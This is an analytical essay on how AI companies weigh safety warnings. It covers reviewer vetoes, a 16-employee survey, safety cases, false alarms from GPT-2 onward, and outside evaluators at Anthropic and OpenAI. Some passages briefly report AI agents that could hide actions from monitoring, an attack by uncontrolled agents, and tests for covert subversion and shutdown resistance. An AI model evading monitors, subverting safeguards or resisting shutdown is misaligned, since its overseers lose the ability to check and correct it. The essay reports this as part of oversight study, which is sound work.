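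These figures depend on reviewers judging the same way under every rule, and reviewers probably don't. A reviewer who can stop a launch on her own may hesitate to object unless she is certain, while one of five voters may object over a mild worry because her vote rarely decides the outcome.

In September 2026 OpenAI suggested that several senior people review the safety documents for each frontier reinforcement learning run and that each be able to veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The reviewers would include the head or vice-president of the research group, the head of safety and the chief scientist. If these three reviewers had the error rates above and erred independently, they would block 27% of safe runs and miss 2.7% of dangerous ones. But their errors may not be independent, because two of them lead research and all three would normally read the same document,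 which the team that wants the run would have helped to write.

thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the vetoes but wanted the board and ordinary technical staff to have them too, so that they weren't all at one level of management. The table supports this to the extent that people at other levels see different evidence. A technical employee who reads the model's records every day probably does. A director who reads the same summary as the chief scientist doesn't, though she has less to gain from the run.

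OpenAI also proposed that the research leaders who run the training should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. That gives them a reason to take it seriously. But if their own managers reward smooth approval over candour, it could also give them a reason to want a safety case that shows no doubts.

### A survey of sixteen colleagues

Anthropic has asked its staff whether a model can do their jobs, because a model that can do AI research could speed up the development of its successors. In 2025 this survey was one of several evaluations. The system card for Claude Opus 4 has a section on an "internal model use survey", and the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* lists a similar survey after automated tests such as training a language model and writing a compiler.

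By February 2026, Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of its tests for autonomous work, so these tests could no longer show that a model fell short. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the company instead based its conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 primarily on survey answers from 16 employees. Anthropic claimed that the model couldn't easily automate the work of the company's entry-level researchers, and therefore that the risk from automated research was very low.

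One question was whether the model had less than a 50% chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR found that one of the 16 people had never directly answered this question, and wrote its review assuming that Anthropic would correct the report to make that clear.

One missing answer matters in a survey of only 16 people. If the 16 were a random sample and all of them said no, up to 17% of similar staff could still have said yes, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the missing answer would have been yes, that upper limit rises to 26%. Anthropic's sample probably wasn't random, since the people asked would need to use the model a lot to have a useful opinion.

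The question's wording hides more disagreement than the sample does. Sixteen people would all answer "less than 50%" whether they each put the chance at 40% or at 1%, and a report could describe them as unanimous in either case. Anthropic would learn far more by asking each person for a number, and readers would learn more if it published all 16.

Companies also have to be careful when they go back to people who gave a worrying answer. Some people will have misread the question, so it is reasonable to check. But a company that checks only those who gave the worrying answer will find only the mistakes on that side, and will miss a colleague who said no because she misunderstood "modest improvements". People can also tell which answer prompted the follow-up, and some will decide they are less sure than they first said. A fair follow-up would ask a few people from each side to explain their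 answers, and would publish the original answers along with the revised ones.

Employees know things about a model that no test measures, such as whether it loses track of a project after two days. The survey is a reasonable way to collect this knowledge, but it is weak evidence that the risk is very low, especially as the 16 employees surveyed work together, talk about the model and may own shares in the company that sells it.

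### Safety cases and the document the executive reads

A safety case is a document meant to show the reasoning behind such a finding. Safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI companies did (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). A safety case starts with a main claim, for example that staff can use the model on the company's code without unacceptable risk. It then lists the smaller claims that would make the main claim true, such as the two conditions the three reviewers voted on, and gives the evidence for them.

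This structure can show exactly where people disagree. The evaluator's doubt belongs beside the claim that the tests revealed the model's full capability, and the engineer's beside the claim about safeguards. The chief executive could see that an expert objects to each condition, which the vote didn't show. He would still have to decide how much risk to accept. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines "safe enough" as not posing unacceptable risk, and a safety case can't define "unacceptable".

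The people who write a safety case are usually trying to get something approved. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Engineers had completed a safety case for the type the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found that they had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. The contractor had left many hazards open or unclassified, and failed to make this clear to its customer when it handed over the work. The paperwork included these doubts, but the people relying on its conclusion didn't take in that part.

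A high estimate can be lost even if nobody conceals it. Suppose the five reviewers give all five numbers in their report to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the senior staff who advise the chief executive on launches. The group's memo gives the median, 2%, and mentions one higher estimate. The slide for the chief executive reads "Severe harm: low, within limit". Each person fairly summarized the previous document, but the chief executive can't tell from the slide that one reviewer said 30%, or that this was the reviewer who had read the records. In 1958 James March and Herbert Simon called this "uncertainty absorption". People in organizations pass on their conclusions from the evidence instead of the evidence itself, so readers further up have little to check.

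OpenAI's September guidelines seem designed to resist this. Thezvi's list of their headings includes "Dissents (pre-mortems)", so a safety case for a training run should record disagreement and imagined failures alongside the argument for proceeding. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they can't yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out internal and external deployment. In November OpenAI listed safety cases among the new processes it had introduced.

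A section for dissent in a safety case is useful only if people are willing to write in it. OpenAI's research leaders describe the company's daily safety debates as "often spirited and highly critical", according to Financial Express. But if the dismissal of three safety researchers has made their former colleagues afraid to disagree, as Korbak and colleagues fear, some safety cases will have an empty dissent section and look the same as those on which everybody agreed.

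The chief executive can reduce this problem without a new framework. He can ask for one page with all five numbers and two or three sentences from each reviewer on what the number depends on and what evidence would change it. Each reviewer should check that the page states their view correctly before he sees it, so that the one who said 30% would know if someone had replaced her number with "low". He can then ask her, in a ten-minute call, what she saw in the records.

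## False alarms and the credibility of safety staff

Suppose the call persuades the chief executive to delay the launch by a month. Engineers retrain the model, and customers then use it for a year without serious harm. At the next launch meeting, the head of product remarks that the researcher's last warning was a false alarm. That complaint is fair only if the original model would also have been harmless, which nobody in the room knows.

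### Why nothing happened

If the original model would have done no harm, the warning was a false alarm. But the retraining may have removed a real fault, in which case the warning prevented harm and the quiet year is the result the researcher wanted. She may also have been early, if the fault was too slight to matter in this model but will be dangerous in a more capable successor.

Whether the delay was justified is a separate question that depends on what people knew when they decided. People are usually right to leave a building when the smoke alarm sounds, even though there is usually no fire. If the researcher had good evidence of a 10% chance of severe harm, a month's delay was probably sensible even if the harm would never have occurred.

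People disagree about what "false alarm" means. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed 804 people by telephone after severe weather and asked them to describe a false alarm. About 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen, while 35% described a warning with no good reason behind it. Some thought forecasters had lied to them. A head of product who calls a safety researcher's warning a false alarm could mean that it was reasonable but didn't come true, or that it had no good reason behind it, and the researcher may well take the remark as an accusation.

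Outsiders have even less evidence, since they see only a delay, a launch and no disaster. The company still has the original model and could keep testing it in a sandbox to find out whether the fault was real, but it has little reason to publish the result. If the fault was real, customers may worry about the next model, and if it wasn't, investors may ask why the company lost a month.

### How often good reviewers are wrong

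Suppose one model in a hundred is dangerous, and a company's reviewers catch 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 5% of the safe ones. Over 10,000 models, they would catch 90 of the 100 dangerous models and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 safe ones.

| | Reviewers warn | Reviewers don't warn |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 90 | 10 |
| Safe models | 495 | 9,405 |

The reviewers rarely flag a safe model, but because safe models outnumber dangerous ones 99 to 1, only 90 of their 585 warnings (about 15%) are correct.

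The company should still listen to its safety staff. If a delay prevents the harm, heeding every warning causes 585 delays and prevents 90 harms, so it is worthwhile whenever the harm is more than 6.5 times as bad as a delay. A serious attack on a hospital's computers would easily be that much worse than a few weeks of lost sales.

An executive who sees the warnings one at a time may lose patience. Suppose he initially thinks his reviewers are equally likely to be this skilled or to be guessing, and that only 1% of guessers' warnings would be true. He then sees ten false alarms in a row. Guessers would produce such a run 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰) and skilled reviewers 19% of the time (0.846¹⁰), so he should put the chance that they are skilled at 19 ÷ (19 + 90), or about 17%. His reasoning is correct, but about one in five skilled teams would also raise ten false alarms in a row.

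Even then, he shouldn't automatically dismiss the eleventh warning. Allowing for both possibilities, it has about a 3.5% chance of being true, so a delay is still worthwhile if the harm would be more than about 29 times as bad as the delay.

This assumes he finds out whether each warning was true. If the company acts on all ten and the action always works, nothing will go wrong whether the reviewers are skilled or guessing, so he should still put even odds on their being skilled. If he counts the ten warnings as false alarms, he will lose faith in good reviewers partly because the company acted on their warnings.

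### Do people stop listening?

The cry-wolf effect is a weaker response to warnings after false alarms. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied it in the laboratory by threatening volunteers with a shock. In some experiments they had three minutes, spread over successive warnings, to protect themselves, and most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. False alarms affected both the volunteers' fear and their protective behaviour, and Breznitz then changed the procedure to try to separate the two. His volunteers expected to feel the shock themselves, whereas an executive who ignores a warning about a model mostly puts other people at risk.

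About three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different shares of false alarms. They estimated that, other things being equal, a tornado would kill between 12% and 29% more people where the share was one standard deviation higher. They couldn't observe whether anyone had heard a warning and ignored it, so this is only indirect evidence that false alarms change how people respond.

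Trainor and colleagues asked people what they had actually done during weather events. They estimate that the odds of taking shelter were about 40% lower in counties where the share of warnings that were false alarms was ten percentage points higher. That share didn't predict how common people thought false alarms were, and nearly two thirds of them thought false alarms were very rare. But the answers came from only 17 weather events, and the response rate was 11%, so some other difference between the counties could explain the difference in sheltering.

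A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), found no such effect. In its four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, a county's actual share of false alarms did not predict whether people took protective action. If anything, people who believed false alarms were common were more likely to act. Several earlier studies of hurricanes and floods also found little or no cry-wolf effect.

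The effect is therefore plausible but far from certain, and none of these studies observed executives. Executives could be less forgiving than the public, because they hear from the same few people each time and lose much more from a delay than a family loses from fifteen minutes in the basement. But they can also ask a researcher why she was wrong, and a siren gives the public no such opportunity.

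### GPT-2 and the warnings that followed

The false alarm that AI companies hear about most often is from February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly coherent paragraphs, but published only a much smaller version. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI listed the uses it feared, such as fake news articles, impersonation and automated spam. It also called the decision an experiment and admitted that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

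OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that this gave the company time to study the risks and benefits of each one. By August, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. It published the full version in November. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat.

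Many researchers had been unimpressed from the start. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described a largely negative reaction among academics who study language processing, some of whom thought OpenAI only wanted publicity. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, said the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one.

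GPT-2 was probably a false alarm, because the feared harms didn't appear even after the full release. Delaying that release probably didn't prevent them, since other groups could build the same thing. The delay may still have been justified as a precaution, because OpenAI had little evidence either way and it lasted only nine months. OpenAI's later *Our principles* is more critical, calling the concern "a misplaced worry", though it credits the episode with leading the company to release models step by step and learn from their use. thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, warns against concluding that OpenAI was merely silly without working out exactly why the decision was a mistake. If the mistake was overestimating GPT-2, withholding a more capable model wouldn't necessarily be a mistake.

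People who retell the GPT-2 story usually leave out OpenAI's doubts. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* says OpenAI declared the model "too dangerous to release", a phrase that doesn't appear in the company's announcement. The researcher in the launch meeting could be misremembered in the same way. If she says she isn't sure but would rather wait, her colleagues may remember a year later that she predicted a disaster.

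In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting security holes. Journalists immediately compared it with GPT-2. The comparison was natural because Clark had co-founded Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been OpenAI's research director in 2019. But Anthropic had much better evidence than OpenAI had then. It reported thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old fault in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In one test the model produced 181 working attacks, compared with two by its predecessor. Willison wrote that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but expected the caution to be justified here. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reported that security experts agreed the abilities mattered, though not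 all of them accepted the most alarming claims.

On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Fable 5, to everyone. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) noted that the company had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing just over a week earlier. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, wrote that Anthropic had "played the media like a fiddle" and reminded readers of GPT-2.

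Marcus treats the release as evidence that the warning was hype, but it is also consistent with a sincere warning, because Anthropic had said in April that it would release such models once it had suitable safeguards. The two months also gave selected companies time to find and fix holes in their own software. If they fixed some that criminals would have used, the warning prevented attacks that nobody can count. To tell these explanations apart, an outsider would need to know how well the safeguards work and what the companies fixed. Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic’s new AI model?* also opens with GPT-2, and concludes that people shouldn't dismiss Amodei's warnings.

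### The biology safeguards of 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic added stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to make biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent in July. Neither company claimed to have shown that its model could do this.

That summer, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran an experiment that could test the concern, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through five tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants used harmless materials and had no teacher. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models, including Claude Opus 4, with the safety filters switched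 off.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. People in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial can't establish that the 2025 safeguards were a false alarm. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (69% against 55%) and got further through most of the procedures. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. But the trial split the work into separate and partly simplified tasks, so even the people who succeeded didn't show that they could make a virus from start to finish.

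Results from tasks done on a computer look much more alarming. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. An evaluator who had seen only that study would have had good reason to warn the chief executive, much more than one who had seen only the laboratory trial. Neither study tested models as capable as those of late 2026, so the warning may turn out to have been early rather than wrong.

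Whether the precaution was justified depends mostly on how much it hinders legitimate users. A company can defend filters that occasionally annoy a biology student even if the probability of harm is very low, but it needs better evidence to defend filters that often block vaccine researchers.

### After the incidents of 2026

People who had warned about uncontrolled AI agents could cite the attack on Hugging Face as evidence. In the earlier arithmetic, a single true warning would raise the discouraged executive's estimate that the reviewers are skilled from 17% to about 76%, because skilled reviewers are 15 times as likely as guessers to give one. But he should extend that trust only to the people who gave the warning, and mainly on its subject, which for the two OpenAI employees was monitoring. The attack provides much weaker support for a colleague who expects human extinction within ten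 years.

The public seems to hold its existing views more firmly than before. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* complained that only two views were being heard: that AI has a good chance of killing everyone, and that such warnings are marketing. It rejected the marketing theory because talk of pauses threatens the companies' revenue and planned stock-market listings. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* argued that the companies did have a financial interest in making their models sound all-powerful, but it took the danger of cyberattacks seriously. In late October, *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) still accused researchers who predict extinction of having no evidence, and placed their warnings in a long history of hype. Kokal's *'AI doomers' and which risks they choose to highlight* reports that Linnea Laestadius, a public health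 researcher, told a Milwaukee radio station that it is "very hard as an outsider to judge any of this".

These few commentators may not represent wider opinion, and they mostly judge AI companies and their leaders rather than safety staff. But a listener who thinks a chief executive exaggerates for money may also discount the company's alignment researcher, even if she has never spoken in public and wanted the launch stopped.

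The evidence that false alarms have weakened safety staff inside the companies is anecdotal. OpenAI's verdict on GPT-2 is the closest to a first-hand account, but it shows the company regretting its own caution, not an executive ignoring a colleague who had been wrong before. The executives who reportedly set aside the warnings about monitoring cited release dates rather than earlier mistakes. No company appears to have published a record of its staff's warnings and what followed each one, so outsiders can't check whether executives listen less after a false alarm. Such a record might also miss some of the damage, because a researcher who fears looking foolish again may wait for stronger evidence before speaking up.

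### Repairing credibility

Reviewers can reduce false alarms by warning less often, but they will then miss more dangerous models. Suppose they demand more evidence, so that they wrongly flag only 1% of safe models but catch 70% of dangerous ones instead of 90%. About 41% of their warnings would be true, but for every 10,000 models reviewed, they would miss 30 dangerous ones instead of 10. If the company heeds every warning, the stricter standard is better only when the harm from missing a dangerous model is less than about 21 times as bad as a delay.

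The result changes if people act less often on warnings they distrust. Suppose the company acts on half the warnings from the first set of reviewers and 90% of those from the stricter set. It would stop 45 dangerous models with the first and 63 with the second. It is unknown whether AI executives behave this way, and the tornado studies don't answer the question. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that American forecasters have raised their threshold for tornado warnings, and now miss more storms and give people less time to take cover. Simmons saw merit in the change, although his 2009 study with Sutter had suggested that trading missed storms against false alarms wouldn't reduce casualties overall.

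Graded warnings lose less information. The researcher could mark one concern as something to check before the next training run and another as a reason to stop today. In *Combating Cry Wolf*, a master's thesis on spoken alarms, Fallon (2004) found that people responded more appropriately to alarms that sounded urgent, which reduced the cry-wolf effect. But unlike an alarm, whose urgency is set by its designer, the researcher chooses how urgent her warnings sound, and if nobody reads the mild ones, she will be tempted to make them all urgent. OpenAI's paging rule limits this by reserving the most urgent alerts for likely security breaches.

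A safety expert can give a probability with her warning. If she says there is a 15% chance that the model will try to use passwords it finds, her colleagues should expect that it probably won't, and the chief executive can weigh that risk against the cost of a delay. As with any track record, this works best for behaviour that people can observe within weeks.

Probabilities help a safety expert's credibility only if somebody records them. Otherwise, people will probably remember only that the expert was alarmed. Before the biology trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of novices without AI and 27% of novices with AI would finish the core tasks. Both figures were much too high. Because the predictions were recorded, anyone can see that the forecasters mainly underestimated how hard laboratory work is, and that their predicted ratio between the groups, 2.25, is within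 the trial's margin of error.

When a safety researcher warns about a model, the company should record what she saw, what she expects to happen and by when, and what result would show that she was wrong. It should keep testing the models it held back, along with some it released without a warning. The tests would confirm that at least some of the averted harms were real, and reveal dangers she missed. This testing won't work well for a model that hides its faults.

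When the chief executive reviews a single warning, he should mostly judge how the reviewer reached it. He can ask whether the records contained what the reviewer said they did, whether the reviewer looked for innocent explanations, and whether the evidence available that day justified the delay. The Navy does much the same when it declines to punish sailors for a mistaken halt. But good method can't excuse an endless series of errors. Skilled reviewers have only about a 4% chance of raising twenty false alarms in a row, so if further testing shows that the last twenty warnings were all false, he has good reason to look for different reviewers.

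## Outside evaluators as a check on internal experts

Those different reviewers could come from outside the company. If the researcher and the evaluator disagree, and the chief executive gains from a launch, it seems sensible to ask somebody who depends on none of them. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access to its internal models, data and staff. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, and both companies made agreements that autumn. But someone has to choose the assessors, and when the dispute is over who is an expert, whoever chooses them is taking a side.

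### Who chooses the outsiders?

The chief executive could call in a firm that specializes in breaking into computers, or one that studies whether models deceive their developers. The security firm will mostly report on what the model can do, which is the evaluator's subject, and the deception specialists on what it may be hiding, which is the researcher's. By picking one, he partly accepts that side's account of the problem before the review starts. He also has to judge which outsiders are competent, and he is no better at this than he was at judging his own staff. If he asks the staff for names, they will probably recommend people who work the way they do.

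A company that chooses its own assessors can also shop around for a favorable report. Suppose each of five firms misses the danger in a dangerous model 30% of the time, independently of the others. If the company hires one firm, the chance that the model is wrongly cleared is 30%. If it can try all five in turn and keep the bad reports private, the chance that at least one clears the model is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. A real company is unlikely to be so crude, but it may well favor assessors it found easy to work with before.

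Assessors can face pressure even when the companies they assess don't pay them. According to METR's *Featured Research*, the nonprofit takes no payment for its risk assessments, though AI companies have given it access to models and tokens to run them. But METR can't assess a company that stops inviting it. It investigated the Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research, and the two organizations changed their report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI, but stood by their findings. They also acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. They deserve credit for disclosing this, since another assessor might feel the same pressure and not mention it.

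A company can reduce the problem by giving the choice to someone who has less to gain from this launch than the chief executive does, even if that person isn't perfectly neutral. On the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's dissent panels, one member normally comes from the dissenter's list. The researcher and the evaluator could likewise each name an outsider, or the board could make the appointment.

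### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The six cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architectures. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR's people as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. An alignment researcher at Anthropic could therefore show METR her records without asking her manager to arrange a meeting, unless the records revealed a model's architecture.

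METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto the findings but can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. Readers will therefore at least know that something is missing and whether METR agrees with removing it.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside assessors, and only METR is in the top one. Assessors in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It is reasonable to give new assessors limited access at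 first, but Anthropic will decide whether to expand SecureBio's access after seeing its review, which gives SecureBio a reason to be agreeable.

The terms may have improved through bargaining. In a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Three days later, Anthropic's position with some evaluators had apparently shifted. Anthropic responded that this description didn't fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions.

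Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. But a bank doesn't choose its inspectors, and their agency can order it to change. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs wrote that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" because they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He still preferred the arrangement to having none.

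### The summer pilot at OpenAI

OpenAI had tried something similar earlier. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents for misaligned behaviour. They could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the devices they used never left the premises.

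In three weeks the two researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. This is good evidence that outsiders can find vulnerabilities that a company's own experts have missed. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its safeguards in live systems, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes.

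OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. Unlike in some previous evaluations, METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose the redactions. They expected future evaluations to be more transparent and said they hadn't designed this one to give the public a full view of the monitoring system, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*.

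METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states at the top that, apart from exceptions it notes, no company redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. Readers can rely on that statement. Without it, they couldn't tell whether a mild summary meant that the assessors had found little or that a company had removed a lot.

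### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors, announced on 16 November, give each assessor a different task. The assessors can generally publish their findings after OpenAI redacts confidential information. The table draws on the terms thezvi quoted.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Particular terms on publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether anyone would detect it | Two reports, which can explain how redactions affect the conclusions |
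| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed | None beyond the general rule |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of the alignment tests OpenAI runs after training | No public results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training, to find and correct faults | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

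Six of Apollo's staff will spend four months testing four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their safeguards, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. The alignment researcher in the meeting doubts the last claim. If Apollo's separate tests also give reason to doubt it, she will have independent support that her teammates can't give her.

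OpenAI can withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos*. The same limit applies to redactions in Apollo's reports. Apollo may publish a conclusion without being able to show all the evidence for it. Readers then have to trust Apollo much as the chief executive has to trust his experts.

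METR will choose its own priorities within the selected run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI have a preliminary agreement on a further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but haven't settled its scope. Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. Thezvi thinks its work looks a lot like contracting, and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down.

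### What an employee would see

In September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", but critics say the November terms fall well short of that. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow scopes. She said only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal chat. Korbak, whom OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

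The restriction on conversations matters most for deference to expertise. Apollo can talk to employees OpenAI has selected, and it can suggest others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If someone OpenAI hasn't approved contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what an approved employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

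If the alignment researcher isn't on the list, she can't tell Apollo about her records without letting her employer know that she wants to. She may decide against it, especially if she knew the three researchers whose dismissals involved contact with outsiders. The company has then chosen both its evaluators and which employees they hear from.

A fixed scope can also stop assessors from following up on what they find. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, but needed six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, Apollo itself argues that a fully independent assessment requires the same access as an employee, including to records a developer might prefer to hide. As an example, John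 Steidley of Palisade Research said that if a model does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down, only someone who has seen the training data can tell whether the developer trained it for that test.

OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also notes that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. A short pilot is a sensible way to begin, and OpenAI chose good assessors. But Anthropic had agreed to broader terms with METR a month earlier, so the lack of standards can't fully explain OpenAI's narrower terms.

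### The White House Accord and state law

In late September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that Trump has called "morally binding". Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but the accord includes no method for it, so a company could plausibly claim to have complied by letting one friendly assessor answer one narrow question. According to ITPro, OpenAI cites its commitments under the accord as a reason for the November agreements. The company's announcement doesn't mention Altman's broader pledge, as thezvi points out.

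Illinois law will require audits starting in 2028, and California has a registry of auditors. Even when an audit is required, a company can choose an auditor it expects to be lenient unless someone else makes the appointment. A registry can exclude unqualified auditors, but it doesn't solve this problem if companies may choose anyone on it.

More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter saying that outside evaluators need, at minimum, control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Until a law requires these conditions, each evaluator has to negotiate them with the company it is about to evaluate.

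### What assessors need, and how few there are

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a proper audit as one that examines the whole company, including internal deployment and how it makes safety decisions, as well as its models. Auditors would see training processes and governance records, interview staff, and set their own criteria instead of using the company's preferred ones. Thezvi notes that none of OpenAI's four assessments tests whether the company follows its own safety practices. The closest is a follow-up that Transluce and OpenAI intend to begin in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

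The paper grades audits on four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best current practice. Level 2, its near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more access and less reliance on what the company tells the auditors. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody can yet do an audit at level 3 or 4. So even in a very good audit today, the auditors must take some of the company's statements on trust.

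To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose financial ties, work under standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the accountants who audit American public companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government, which has interests of its own but doesn't sell the model, would have the final say on its standards.

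Several of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo or Transluce, which could gain from more demand for audits. But they are also among the few people who have tried to do such audits. The paper calls for the supply of auditors to grow quickly without a loss of quality, and suggests that organizations combine when none has all the necessary skills.

Outside evaluators are so scarce that the same names keep appearing. METR is assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI, and it has since hired Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's former chief scientist, according to Mint. Two reports from such a small circle may not be very independent of each other. To protect secrets, the companies and evaluators have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If that rule applied to whole organizations, METR would have to drop one of the two companies, and there is no obvious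 replacement with comparable experience.

### From a finding to a decision

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced that any outside assessor can stop a launch or a training run. OpenAI describes outside assessments as additional evidence that helps inform its deployment decisions. In 2025, before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, METR reviewed the company's method for testing whether someone could retrain the model for dangerous uses. According to METR (2025), its 17 recommendations went to OpenAI's researchers and Safety Advisory Group. That group itself only advises the chief executive.

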